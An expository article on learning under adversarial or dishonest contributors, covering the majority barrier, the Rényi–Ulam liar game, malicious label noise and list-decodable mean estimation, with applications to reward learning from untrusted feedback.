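# How much adversarial feedback a learner can tolerate, and how learning can survive a dishonest majority

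## What a learner can and cannot tell when contributors may lie

Machine learning systems often depend on information from many separate sources. People rate a chatbot's answers, phones send updates to a shared model, shoppers review products, and one AI system grades another's output. Some of these sources make mistakes, and some may lie. Statisticians have studied how bad data distort estimates since the 1960s, and computer scientists later studied the harder case in which an opponent picks the bad data to mislead. The problem matters for reward learning, which infers from feedback what to train an AI system to do, because that feedback is the main evidence of what people want.

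A learner tries to find something out, such as the answer to a question, an average, or which items in a collection are good. It relies on contributors, meaning anyone or anything that supplies data, ratings, labels or model updates. A fraction α of them are honest. Honest contributors can make mistakes, but they do so independently of one another. The learner assumes nothing about the remaining 1 − α. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) allows the rest of the data to be very biased, arbitrary, or the work of an adversary trying to obscure the truth. The learner may know α or a lower bound on it, but it does not know which contributors are honest.

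Adversarial contributors may also work together. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, allow unreliable raters to collude with full knowledge of how the reliable ones behave. Models differ in how much else the adversary can see. In the oldest, due to the statistician Peter Huber, the adversary chooses a source of bad data without looking at the honest data. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, works with a stronger adversary, who inspects the whole dataset and then replaces any chosen fraction of it. In *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023), this adversary also knows the true model and the learner's algorithm.

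*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) studies how to decide which of two known distributions produced a sample when an adversary corrupts part of the data. An adversary who sees the data before corrupting it gains surprisingly little, doing about as much damage as one who corrupts blindly but controls a slightly larger share. Misjudging that share can hurt the learner much more. In some cases, a test built for slightly too little corruption is no better than a coin toss, however much data the learner collects.

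### Random error and adversarial error

Random error averages out. If each of 100 raters is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote is right about 97% of the time. With 1,000 such raters, the majority is wrong less than once in a billion votes. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the first theorem of this kind in 1785, for a choice between two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists its premises as majority voting, competence (each voter is right more often than wrong) and independence.

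The same thing happens when a learner trains on labelled examples and a random process flips each label with probability p. A candidate rule that is truly wrong on a fraction r of cases will disagree with the noisy labels on a fraction p + (1 − 2p)r of them, on average. When p is below one half, 1 − 2p is positive, so the rule with the fewest true errors still has the fewest expected disagreements. Diochnos (2026) uses this in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* to explain why learning can survive random flips at any rate below one half. The noise makes good and bad rules harder to tell apart, so the learner needs more data.

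The same factor appears in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), in a reinforcement learning setting where all the test scores in a group of responses are reversed together with probability p. The average training signal shrinks to 1 − 2p times its true size but keeps its direction as long as p is below one half. This result depends on that corruption rule, and a verifier that errs more systematically may not preserve the direction.

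Adversarial error does not shrink as the crowd grows. If 51% of raters agree on a false answer, the majority vote is wrong whether there are 100 raters or a million.

"Adversarial" here describes a worst-case assumption, not a motive. If 51 of 100 raters learned the same wrong fact from the same textbook, their reports would look exactly like those of 51 conspirators, and any mathematical result that holds for the conspirators would hold for them too. Kamath likewise counts both a data curator's innocent errors and deliberate poisoning as contamination. A learner cannot take independence for granted even when contributors are honest. Dietrich (2008) concluded that no single notion of probability justifies both premises of Condorcet's theorem at once, and that under the notions he found most interesting, independence is the premise to weaken.

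Under the worst-case assumption, a guarantee against adversaries also protects against shared bias. But an impossibility result shows only that *some* behaviour by the bad contributors would defeat the learner, and real contributors may be far less damaging.

### One hundred raters, one question

Suppose 100 raters answer a yes/no question whose true answer is "yes". Honest raters know the answer and report it. With 49 liars, the tally is 51 to 49 for "yes" and the majority is right, but with 51 liars it is 49 to 51 and the majority is wrong.

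Siding with the minority is not a reliable solution. It works if the learner knows that there are exactly 51 liars and that they always lie. But an adversarial contributor may report anything, including the truth, so two of the 51 could say "yes" and make the minority wrong. If there are only 49 liars, siding with the minority is a mistake even without this tactic.

At 50 on each side, no rule of any kind helps:

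| | Raters 1–50 | Raters 51–100 | What the learner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1: the truth is "yes" | honest, report "yes" | adversarial, report "no" | 1–50 "yes", 51–100 "no" |
| World 2: the truth is "no" | adversarial, report "yes" | honest, report "no" | 1–50 "yes", 51–100 "no" |

Every individual report is the same in both worlds, so the totals are too. A learner that answers "yes" is wrong in World 2, and one that answers "no" is wrong in World 1.

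### The general argument

The impossibility proof is a symmetry argument, which shows that two different truths can produce exactly the same reports. Take any question and two possible truths, A and B. When A is true, the honest half report what honest contributors report under A, and the adversarial half imitate honest contributors under B. When B is true, the two halves swap roles. The learner receives the same input either way, so even with unlimited computing power it gives the same answer, or the same odds of each answer if it randomises. Its chances of being right under A and under B therefore add up to at most one, so in at least one of the two cases its chance of being right is at most half. If fewer than half of the contributors are honest, the argument still holds, because the extra adversarial contributors can report the same thing in both cases.

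Dishonest contributors imitate honest ones in different ways in different fields. Steinhardt and colleagues describe dishonest raters who copy the honest ones but shuffle the items, so that their ratings have the same internal consistency but point to the wrong items. In *Distributed Download from an External Data Source in Faulty Majority Settings* (2024), where computers jointly fetch a file, the faulty machines run the honest protocol on a copy of the file with one bit flipped.

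In reward learning, the symmetry can appear between positive and negative signs. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on simulated experts' comparisons and learn a trust value for each expert, which becomes negative if the expert seems to consistently prefer the worse option. The predicted probability of each comparison depends only on trust multiplied by the difference in reward. Reversing the signs of the reward and every trust value together leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the data fit reliable experts and reversed experts equally well.

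Their method breaks the tie by starting from a reward of zero, which lets the larger group set the initial direction. They ran it on every possible mix of 10 reliable, random and adversarial experts. It learned the right reward about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones, did about as well as chance when the two were equal in number, and learned the reversed reward when adversarial experts outnumbered reliable ones. Random experts had little effect unless the other two groups were nearly equal in size. So a panel with fewer than half reliable members could still succeed, as long as they outnumbered the adversarial members and the rest were guessing. Even with a reliable majority, a version that started from a large random reward found the right one only about 57% of the time.

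When the adversary controls less than half the data, it can hide some differences between truths but not others. Differences here are measured by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. To make A and B look alike, the adversary has to fill in whatever the honest reports under one truth lack compared with the other. If α is the honest share of the data, this takes a share α × (distance) of all the data, and the adversary controls 1 − α. It can therefore disguise any two truths whose honest reports lie within (1 − α)/α of each other. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) builds this threshold into a general lower bound on error. With 90% honest data the threshold is about 0.11, so the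 adversary can disguise only truths that already look similar. At α = ½ it reaches 1, and every pair of truths can look the same.

Reports therefore fail once half the contributors are adversaries, even if the honest ones are always right. If honest contributors make mistakes, a much smaller share of adversaries can be enough. Suppose 100 honest raters are each right 60% of the time, and 20 adversaries join them. If the truth is "yes", the honest raters give about 60 "yes" and 40 "no", and the adversaries add 20 "no". If the truth is "no", the counts are reversed. The expected tally is 60 to 60 either way, so the learner can't tell which answer is true, even though only a sixth of the raters are lying.

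An adversary can also defeat a learner by concentrating false examples on a rare case. Diochnos presents a theorem by Michael Kearns and Ming Li about malicious noise, where the adversary may replace whole examples instead of only changing their labels. Suppose two rules agree on a common case that makes up 90% of honest examples and disagree on a rare case that makes up the other 10%. A learner that must keep its error below 10% has to get the rare case right. Out of every 110 examples, 100 are honest, and 10 of those show the rare case with its true label. The adversary controls the other 10 and makes each of them the rare case with the false label. The learner then sees the rare case equally often with each label and cannot tell which rule is correct, even though the adversary supplied only one example in eleven. In general, a learner that must keep its error below ε cannot tolerate malicious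 noise at a rate of ε/(1 + ε) or more, whatever the sample size. If the adversary can only change the labels of randomly selected examples, honest labels outnumber false ones in every kind of case at any noise rate below one half, and learning is again possible.

### What the majority barrier rules out

The majority barrier is the point at which half of the contributors are adversarial. Past it, a learner can no longer identify the right answer from the reports alone. The barrier does not apply to a learner that has any other source of information or that may give more than one answer. The cases that follow test three ways to get past the barrier.

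One option is for the learner to return a list of possible answers instead of a single answer, which theorists call list-decodable learning. When contributors split 50–50 on a yes/no question, the list "yes, no" contains the right answer but tells us nothing new. A list of two is much more informative when the unknown is an average that could take any value. If a fraction α of contributors are honest, at most 1/α separate groups are large enough to be the honest one, so a learner that expects 20% of contributors to be honest has at most five groups to consider.

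The learner can then use a small amount of trusted data, meaning examples or ratings known to be honest, to choose among the candidates. Charikar and colleagues expect the number of trusted points needed to grow only with the logarithm of the list's length. An adversary who knew which items the learner would check could be honest about those and lie about the rest, so Steinhardt and colleagues have the learner's side make its own ratings after all the raters have reported.

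A learner can also keep a record of how accurate each contributor has been. This works only if the learner sometimes finds out the truth and contributors keep their identities, since an adversary who can open new accounts at will (Sybil identities) can abandon a bad record. Theorists usually judge such learners by their regret, which is how much worse they did in total, over many decisions, than the best fixed choice in hindsight. The average regret per decision falls towards zero if total regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions, whereas proportional growth means the learner continues to do worse than the best fixed choice by a roughly constant amount per decision.

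*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) applies this measure to evaluators who are truthful in most situations and biased in a few important ones. The fixed choice is then a rule that picks an action for each situation. Without outside checks, two worlds can produce identical feedback but have different best actions, and in one of them regret grows in proportion to time. If dishonest evaluators dominate 10% of situations, and the wrong action there adds 0.2 to regret, regret in that world is at least 50 after 10,000 decisions and 5,000 after a million. With occasional audits against the truth, the learner builds up a record for each evaluator in each kind of situation, and its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions, plus a term for whatever bias it chooses to tolerate. In the paper's experiments, the audited learner recovered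 the true reward when 80% of the evaluators were adversarial.

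## Finding a hidden answer by asking questions, some answered falsely

When every contributor answers the same yes/no question, the majority answer is right as long as most contributors know the answer and report it honestly. Most learning problems involve many different questions, and a liar who can choose which ones to answer falsely can mislead the learner with far fewer lies. Mathematicians have measured this effect with a version of Twenty Questions that Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam invented independently. A responder thinks of one of N objects, and a questioner tries to identify it with yes/no questions, knowing that some answers may be false.

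In Ulam's original puzzle the responder could lie only once. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, let the responder lie in up to a fixed share f of all answers. Each answer here plays the part of a contributor, so the honest fraction α is 1 − f. The questioner wins only by identifying the object with certainty. How large f can be depends on the rules:

| Rules of the game | The questioner can win if f is below |
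|---|---|
| The responder sees all the questions before answering any | one quarter |
| The questioner chooses each question after hearing the previous answer | one third |
| The same, but lies may never exceed a share f of the answers given so far | one half |

Below each limit, the number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of N. Above it, no number of questions is enough once there are more than a few objects.

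### Questions fixed in advance

A questioner can guard against lies by asking each question many times and taking the majority answer, but a small fraction of lies can defeat this method if they all concern the same question. Suppose there are about a million objects, numbered in binary with 20 digits, and the questioner asks about each digit 50 times. A responder who lies 25 times about one digit produces a tie, so the questioner cannot tell apart two objects that differ only in that digit. Those 25 lies are 2.5% of the 1,000 answers. Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (2004), in *On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar*, proved that no other way of dividing 1,000 such questions among the digits would withstand 25 lies.

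Asking about several digits together works better, for example whether the third, eighth and fifteenth digits contain an odd number of 1s. Each digit then affects the answers to many questions, so the responder can no longer hide it by lying about just one. Error-correcting codes protect messages on unreliable lines in the same way. The sender turns each possible message into a longer string of bits, called a codeword, and the receiver looks for the codeword closest to the string that arrived. In the guessing game, an object is a possible message, its true answers are the codeword, and a lie is a flipped bit.

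Even the best code fails once about a quarter of the answers are lies. A responder who knows all the questions can look for two objects whose true answers differ on only half of them. The responder gives the shared answer where the two objects agree, and gives each object's answer half the time where they differ. The answers then fit both objects equally well, and only a quarter of them are lies whichever object is the real one.

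A counting argument shows that the responder can always find two objects whose true answers differ on about half the questions or fewer. If the true answer to a question is "yes" for *a* of the *M* objects, then *a*(*M* − *a*) pairs of objects differ on that question, which is at most *M*²/4. There are *M*(*M* − 1)/2 pairs, so the average pair differs on at most a fraction *M*/(2(*M* − 1)) of the questions, which is barely more than half when *M* is large. *On the Capacity of Memoryless Adversary* (2014) gives a short version of this count, known as the Plotkin bound. According to *Generalized List Decoding* (2019), a code that can correct a fraction ¼ + ε of flipped bits has at most 1 + 1/(4ε) codewords. If 26% of the answers can be lies, the questioner can therefore distinguish at most 26 objects, however many questions they ask. Below 25%, the number of objects can grow exponentially with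 the number of questions.

### Questions chosen as the answers arrive

A questioner who hears each answer before choosing the next question can concentrate on the objects that are still possible, while the responder must answer without knowing what the next question will be. The equivalent in coding is a sender who learns, after each bit, what the receiver got. *Binary Error-Correcting Codes with Minimal Noiseless Feedback* (2022) recounts that Elwyn Berlekamp showed in a 1964 thesis that such feedback raises the tolerable fraction of errors from one quarter to one third.

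Gupta and Zhang (2024) prove in *List Decoding Bounds for Binary Codes with Noiseless Feedback* that no questioner can do better. Their proof uses only three candidates, A, B and C. Suppose the questioner asks n questions, where n is a multiple of three, and the responder may lie up to n/3 times. Each candidate has a tally of the answers that would be lies if it were the real object. A candidate remains possible as long as its tally is at most n/3, and the responder wins if two candidates are still possible at the end.

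Any yes/no question splits three candidates into two groups, one of which contains at most one candidate. The responder can therefore always give an answer that is false for at most one of them. Over n questions, the three candidates' tallies of false answers then add up to at most n. If the tallies rise evenly, each ends at about n/3 and all three candidates remain possible.

But the questioner may be able to make the tallies rise unevenly. With n = 30, the responder can lie up to 10 times. If the questioner alternates between "Is it B?" and "Is it C?" and the responder always answers "no", the tallies after 30 questions will be 0, 15 and 15, and the questioner will know that the object is A.

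The responder avoids this by changing strategy when the second-lowest tally reaches n/3. In the example, this happens after 20 questions, when the tallies are 0, 10 and 10. From then on, the responder answers as if B were the hidden answer. B's tally stays at 10, and A's rises by at most one for each of the 10 remaining questions. Both finish at 10 or less, so the questioner cannot tell A from B.

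The same thing happens whatever the questioner asks. Suppose the second-lowest tally reaches n/3 after T questions. The highest tally is then also at least n/3, and the three tallies add up to at most T, so the lowest is at most T − 2n/3. The remaining n − T questions can raise it to at most n/3. If the second-lowest tally never reaches n/3, two candidates survive. When there are more than three objects, the responder can pick any three and ignore the rest.

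Dhagat and colleagues give a strategy that works whenever fewer than a third of the answers are lies. The questioner narrows down a range of numbers by asking whether the hidden number is in the left half and, if the answer is "no", whether it is in the right half. Two "no" answers contradict the earlier answer that led to this range, so at least one of the three is a lie. The questioner discards all three and goes back to the previous range. Once the range has shrunk to one number, the questioner keeps asking whether that is the hidden number, and each "no" cancels an earlier "yes".

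Each contradiction uses up at most three questions and at least one lie. If less than a third of the answers can be lies, the responder therefore runs out of them before the questioner runs out of questions. The strategy takes roughly 2 log₂N/(1 − 3f) questions, where N is the number of objects and f is the fraction of answers that may be lies. For a million objects, that is about 100 questions if f is 20% and about 400 if f is 30%. With no lies, 20 questions are enough.

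### A limit on lies at every stage

In the 30-question example, the responder wins by lying at a higher rate early on than the limit allows over the whole game. After 20 questions, B and C are possible only if ten of the answers were lies. If lies could never exceed 45% of the answers at any point in the game, the responder could have told at most nine by then, and the questioner would already have ruled out both B and C.

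Repetition works again under this kind of running limit. The questioner picks a question that splits the remaining candidates into two groups and keeps asking it. Each answer counts against one group or the other, so eventually nearly half of all the answers count against one of them, which is more than the limit allows. The questioner eliminates that group and splits the other. This can take very many questions, but Spencer and Winkler showed that better-designed questions reduce the number to the order of log N.

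The running limit is a strong assumption. With f = 0.4, for example, it guarantees that the first two answers are true. Only the one-third limit applies to a responder who can answer honestly for a long time and then lie many times in a row.

### Accepting a short list

A questioner who is willing to finish with a few candidates instead of one can tolerate more lies. If the questioner may finish with two, the adversary has to keep three candidates possible, which takes more lies than keeping two. Peter Elias and John Wozencraft introduced this idea in coding theory in the late 1950s as list decoding, in which the receiver returns a short list that must include the true message. List-decodable learning later adapted the idea to estimating averages.

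When the questions are fixed in advance, a list of three candidates is enough to get past the one-quarter limit (*On metric properties of maps between Hamming spaces and related graph homomorphisms*, 2015). Longer lists bring the limit closer to one half, but halving the remaining gap takes a list about four times as long. The limit may rise much faster when the questioner can adapt. Gupta and Zhang proved that a list of two raises it from one third to 3/7, or about 43%. For a list of three, they showed that the limit is at most 7/15, or about 46.7%, but it is not known whether any strategy achieves this. The strategy that is optimal for lists of one or two fails at about 46.3% for a list of three.

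The questioner cannot narrow the possibilities to a short list if the responder can lie even slightly more than half the time. The responder can toss a coin for each answer. In a long game, about half of the answers will be false for any given object, so the questioner cannot rule out any object.

In codes without feedback, once the error fraction exceeds one quarter, the messages on even a short list can differ in more than half of their bits, so the receiver may not be able to determine even one bit of the message. The receiver then needs other information to identify the right entry. *Advances in List Decoding of Polynomial Codes* (2026) notes that the receiver may have side information that eliminates some candidates. It adds that the list usually has only one entry when errors are random, so the ambiguity arises mostly when an adversary places them.

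### Learning a rule from randomly mislabelled examples

A learner that trains on labelled examples usually cannot choose its questions and has to learn from whatever cases come up. Its rule only needs to be right about most future cases. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) illustrates this with a customs official learning to recognise smugglers by sight. During training, inspectors search every traveller and tell the official who was smuggling. The official then chooses a rule based on visible features such as nervousness.

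Inspectors sometimes miss a hidden package or blame a traveller whose bag someone else has used. Angluin and Laird assume that each label is wrong with the same probability p, independently of the others. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) classes this noise as benign because it affects all examples in the same way. As in Diochnos's analysis, the official can choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. If ε is the largest error rate the official will accept, any worse rule has an expected rate of disagreement with the labels at least ε(1 − 2p) higher than the true rule's.

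The margin shrinks as p approaches one half, and the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the margin. Suppose the official is choosing among 1,000 rules and wants to be 98% sure of finding one that is right at least 80% of the time. With perfect labels, Angluin and Laird's method needs about 55 examples. It needs about 1,600 if up to 20% of the labels are wrong, and about 14,400 if up to 40% are wrong.

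The official does not have to know p in advance. Angluin and Laird show how to estimate it from the examples if it is below one half. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take an impractical amount of computation, though they give an efficient method for one important class of rules. When p is exactly one half, the labels carry no information about the rule. Above one half they are informative again, but they fit the opposite rule better than the true one.

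### When an adversary chooses the examples

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, study malicious noise, a model that Leslie Valiant proposed. An adversary who knows the true rule and the current state of the learner's algorithm gets to replace each example with probability f. The learner can keep its error rate below ε only if f is less than ε/(1 + ε), which is about 9% when ε is 10% and just under 1% when ε is 1%.

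Their proof relies on false examples of rare cases, as in Diochnos's version, but the learner receives positive and negative examples separately. Suppose the customs official has one file of smugglers and another of innocent travellers, and must be wrong about fewer than 10% of each. Travellers with false-bottomed suitcases make up 90% of the genuine entries in the smuggler file, and families with hand luggage make up 90% of those in the other. The official knows how to classify both. The remaining genuine entries are musicians in one file and surfers in the other, but the official does not know which group smuggles.

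The adversary adds surfers to the musicians' file and musicians to the surfers' file until each file has as many surfers as musicians. The files then look the same whichever group smuggles, and a wrong guess gives an error rate of 10% in both.

Random mistakes at the same 9% rate would have done little harm, because they would put only about nine of every 100 musicians in the wrong file. The adversary succeeds by putting all its errors where the official has the least evidence, just as the responder in the guessing game could defeat a majority vote by telling 25 lies about one digit. The honest entries outnumber the false ones ten to one overall, but most of them concern suitcases and families, which were never in doubt.

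For this reason, to be more accurate, a learner facing random noise needs more examples, while one facing malicious noise has to get the rarer cases right too, and the adversary needs fewer errors to confuse those. Even when f is below the limit, the number of examples needed grows rapidly as f approaches it, according to *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*.

An adversary who controls 9% of the examples can prevent the learner from guaranteeing an error rate much below 10%, but the learner does not necessarily fail completely. Kearns and Li showed that, with enough examples, choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements succeeds whenever f is below ε/4. With 2% malicious examples, a learner can therefore guarantee an error rate only slightly above 8%. The upper limit assumes the least favourable mix of cases, so a learner may be able to tolerate more malicious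 examples if no rare group divides the plausible rules.

A learner that sees only one kind of example can be much easier to mislead. Suppose the official receives only the smuggler file, and 20 of 21 rare groups smuggle. Those 20 groups together make up 10% of the genuine entries, so each accounts for 0.5%. The adversary only has to add entries for the innocent group at about the same rate to make all 21 look alike. Kearns and Li use this argument to show that when a rule requires a combination of features, the tolerable share of malicious examples can fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of features.

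With only the smuggler file, even random mistakes can be hard to overcome. If nearly all innocent travellers are surfers, then nearly all the innocent people inspectors put in that file by mistake will be surfers too. An official who knows only an upper bound on the error rate cannot tell whether the surfers in the file are mistakes or a rare kind of smuggler, and the limit is again ε/(1 + ε). With the file of innocent travellers as well, the official could tell, because surfers would fill most of it.

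## Estimating an average when most of the data are false

If the true average could be any number, false reports may push an estimate as far from it as the adversary likes. The error is limited when the task is to judge individual cases, since even a badly misled customs official can do no worse than misjudge every traveller.

Suppose seven people value a painting at $96, $98, $99, $100, $101, $102 and $104. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both $100. If the last person reports $1 million, the mean rises to about $143,000, but the median stays at $100. If instead the three people with the lowest valuations report $1 million, the median rises only to $104, which is still an honest valuation. A fourth false report would move the median to $1 million.

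The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of bad data that can push its estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. A single bad report can do this to the mean, so the mean's breakdown point with n reports is 1/n, which shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. The median's breakdown point is 4/7 with seven reports and approaches one half in large datasets.

### Why one half is the limit

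The mean and the median both shift with the data, so adding $1,000 to every report adds $1,000 to the estimate. No estimator with this property can withstand having half its data corrupted. This can be proved by replacing half of the points with a shifted copy of the other half.

If four honest valuations are $96, $98, $102 and $104, the adversary can keep the first two and replace the others with $1,096 and $1,098, which are the first two plus $1,000. Subtracting $1,000 from every number in this corrupted dataset gives −$904, −$902, $96 and $98, which again contains two of the honest valuations and two false ones.

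If the estimator could withstand this much corruption, its estimates for both corrupted datasets would lie within some fixed distance b of its estimate for the honest data, and so within 2b of each other. But one dataset is the other with every value lowered by $1,000, so the two estimates differ by $1,000. The adversary can choose a shift larger than 2b for any b, so no such bound exists. The same argument applies to any even number of points. With an odd number, the adversary must corrupt slightly more than half the points, which is why the median of seven valuations breaks down when four are false.

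The proof does not cover estimators that use outside knowledge. If an appraiser knows that the painting is worth between $0 and $200, they can cut off the estimate at those limits. The estimate then no longer always moves with the data, and no number of false reports can push it past $200. False reports can't move an estimator that always answers $100 either, so a high breakdown point does not make an estimate accurate. If half of the reports are $50 and half are $150, knowing the range doesn't reveal which half is honest, so any answer is at least $50 off in one of the two possible cases.

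### Reports that contain many numbers

A contributor often reports many numbers at once, and one phone's update to a shared model may contain millions. A report of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and the learner must estimate the average of the honest contributors' points.

Taking the median of each coordinate keeps the breakdown point at one half, but the small errors in each coordinate add up. Suppose 90% of the points are honest, each of their coordinates follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the adversary puts the other 10% very high in every coordinate. Each median then moves to the value with 50/90, or about 56%, of the honest points below it, so it is 0.14 too high. With 10,000 coordinates, the estimate is a distance of 14 from the true mean.

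Charikar and colleagues give a method that avoids this growth. If at least 51% of the points are honest, it returns one estimate whose error is at most a constant times σ, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of the honest points in any direction. The constant doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, d, though the number of points needed is roughly proportional to d. The method also works when most of the points are false, but it then returns several estimates.

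### A list with one good answer

Clustering researchers proposed list-decodable learning in 2008. Charikar and colleagues call a problem list-decodable with m answers and error ε if an efficient algorithm can return at most m answers, at least one of which is within ε of the truth.

A short list is enough because false points can move the average far only if they look different from the honest ones. The learner can then put them in a separate group.

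Suppose a fraction α = 0.25 of the data are honest. In the paper's argument, a group of points is stable if it contains at least 25% of the data and if every part of it that contains at least α²/2 of all the data, or about 3.1%, has an average within ε of the whole group's.

The learner collects stable groups one by one, and adds a new group only if it shares at most 3.1% of the data with each group already collected. Six such groups would contain 150% of the data if they did not overlap. Overlaps among the 15 pairs can lower that total by at most 47 percentage points, to 103%. That is impossible, so the learner collects at most five groups. For any α, the same argument limits the learner to at most 2/α groups.

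The honest points also form a stable group. So when the learner can add no more groups to the list, the honest group is either already on it or shares more than 3.1% of the data with a group that is. The average of the shared points is within ε of both the honest average and the listed group's average, so those two averages are within 2ε of each other.

The spread of the honest points determines how small ε can be. The shared part may contain only an eighth of the honest points. If the average of that eighth were at distance s from the honest mean, those points would contribute at least s²/8 to the variance in that direction. The variance is at most σ², so s is at most √8 σ, or about 2.8σ. In general the limit is σ√(2/α), so the method's error is of order σ/√α.

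### Finding the outliers

The time needed to check every possible group grows exponentially with the size of the dataset. Charikar and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by giving every data point its own estimate of the average. Each estimate should be close to its own data point, but all the estimates must fit inside one ellipse, and the algorithm penalizes larger ellipses. A false point can then affect the estimates of honest points only by stretching the ellipse.

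The algorithm next looks for outliers. For each point, it tries to replace the point's own estimate with an average of at least αn/2 estimates, where n is the number of points and α is the fraction that are honest. Suppose that out of 100 reports, 25 are honest and lie near 10, another 25 are false and lie near 50, and the remaining 50 are scattered between −10,000 and 10,000. An honest report of 10 has many estimates near it, so an average of 13 of them fits it almost as well as its own. A lone report of 9,000 does not have 13 estimates near it, so any such average fits it badly.

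The worse the replacement fits, the more the algorithm reduces the point's weight, and the worst point's weight drops to zero. The algorithm then recomputes the ellipse with the new weights and repeats the test until the ellipse is small enough.

Honest points can lose weight too, but they keep at least half of it. As long as the ellipse is too large, honest points account for at most a fraction α/2 of the weight removed in each round. The total weight starts at n, so honest points lose at most αn/2 over the whole run, which is half of the αn they started with.

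The false reports near 50 pass this test because they have as many neighbours as the honest ones. The algorithm cannot determine which group is honest, so it includes both on the list.

One pass leaves an error that depends on the size of the region searched. To reduce this error, the algorithm divides the estimates into clusters and runs again inside each one, halving the search radius each time. A division could split the honest group, so the algorithm makes many random divisions, each of which keeps the group together with probability 7/8, and uses results on which at least half of them agree. Finally, it picks non-overlapping balls that each contain nearly αn estimates. There are at most about 1/α such balls, and the algorithm returns their centres as its list.

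One of the centres is within σ/√α of the honest mean, up to a constant and a factor of √log(2/α). With 10,000 dimensions and a variance of 1 in each, a typical honest point is about 100 away from the mean. If a quarter of the points are honest (α = 1/4), σ/√α is 2.

The list can also be useful when nobody is lying. If the data come from several groups of people with different views, each group in turn can be treated as the honest one and the rest as adversarial. The algorithm then finds an estimate near each group's average, provided that every group makes up at least a fraction α of the data and the groups' averages are far enough apart. The required distance is again about σ/√α.

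### Choosing from the list

A learner that needs a single answer from the list can use trusted data. In what Charikar and colleagues call semi-verified learning, the learner receives the untrusted dataset and k trusted points known to come from the same source as the honest ones.

A few trusted points give a poor estimate of the mean in 10,000 dimensions, because each is about 100 away from it. They are much better for choosing between two candidate means, because only the direction from one candidate to the other matters. In *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) project the trusted points onto the line through both candidates and pick the candidate closer to the average of the projected points.

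Suppose the honest points follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and two candidates for their average are a distance of 2 apart, one of them exactly right. In any number of dimensions, a single trusted point is closer to the wrong candidate 16% of the time, while the average of nine trusted points is closer to it about 0.1% of the time.

With m candidates, the learner compares every pair far enough apart for the choice to matter and returns a candidate that wins all its comparisons. The good candidate has to beat at most m − 1 others. Its chance of losing any one comparison falls exponentially with the number of trusted points, so a number of trusted points proportional to log m is enough.

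Charikar and colleagues also show the reverse, that a method that needs k trusted points can be turned into one that needs none but returns a list of answers. The learner draws k points at random from the untrusted data and runs the method as if they were trusted. If a fraction α of the data is honest, all k points are honest with probability α^k, and the method then works. After about (1/α)^k draws, at least one has probably succeeded, so the list of answers probably contains a good one. If a quarter of the data are honest and k = 3, about one draw in 64 contains only honest points, and 192 draws give a 95% chance of at least one such draw. So if no method can produce a list of about (1/α)^k answers that probably contains a good one, k trusted points are not enough to find a good answer.

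Charikar and colleagues prove that one trusted point is enough to fit certain standard families of probability distributions. The untrusted data narrow the possibilities to a small ellipse, and the learner uses the trusted point to choose an answer inside it. But trusted data can only help the learner interpret information that the untrusted data contain. For yes/no ratings of items, Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, calculate the exact honest fraction at which the adversary can turn the whole untrusted dataset into noise.

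A learner may be able to choose the right mean from a list of candidates without trusted data if the adversary is limited in how it can corrupt the samples. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) assumes such a limit and uses a list of candidate means as an intermediate step when more than half of the samples are corrupted. Its algorithm then estimates the mean along the line between each pair of candidates and uses the results to reduce the list to one. This works because of the limit. Without it, an adversary could defeat every such test by placing an exact copy of the honest group elsewhere.

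### A longer list with a smaller error

A learner can use trusted data to pick the best candidate on a list, but this doesn't make that candidate more accurate. When a fraction α of the points are honest and follow a bell curve with variance 1 in every direction, a list of about 1/α candidates can include one with an error of order √log(1/α). No method can improve on that order if its list grows no faster than a power of 1/α.

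The overlap argument from earlier cannot guarantee a small error either. It ensures only that some listed group contains a small part of the honest points, and that part could come entirely from one side of the bell curve. The highest quarter of the curve, for example, averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean.

Chen and colleagues asked whether a longer list could bring the error down to any chosen ε. They proved that it can, with a list of at most

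exp(C log²(1/α)/ε²)

candidates, where C is a constant and log is the natural logarithm. The length does not depend on the number of dimensions.

The proof starts by defining a mean as possible if the density of the data is everywhere at least α times that of a bell curve centred on that mean. The learner collects possible means that are at least ε apart, called candidates, and assigns every location to the nearest one. Let q be the share of a candidate's bell curve that falls in its region. That region must contain at least a fraction αq of the data. Since the regions together contain all the data, the values of q add up to at most 1/α.

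If the candidates are very far apart, each q is at least one half, so their number is at most of order 1/α. Closer candidates have smaller q, so more of them can fit.

To find out how many, Chen and colleagues compare the regions with wedges that divide a single bell curve among the candidates, so the wedges' shares add up to 1. Each candidate's region, when shifted to put the candidate at the origin, contains that candidate's wedge plus a margin of at least ε/2 around it.

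This margin matters more when there are many candidates. If l wedges have equal shares of 1/l, adding the margin multiplies each share by at least about exp(cε√log l), where c is another constant. The values of q then add up to at least that amount. They cannot exceed 1/α, so cε√log l is at most log(1/α), which gives

log l ≤ log²(1/α)/(c²ε²).

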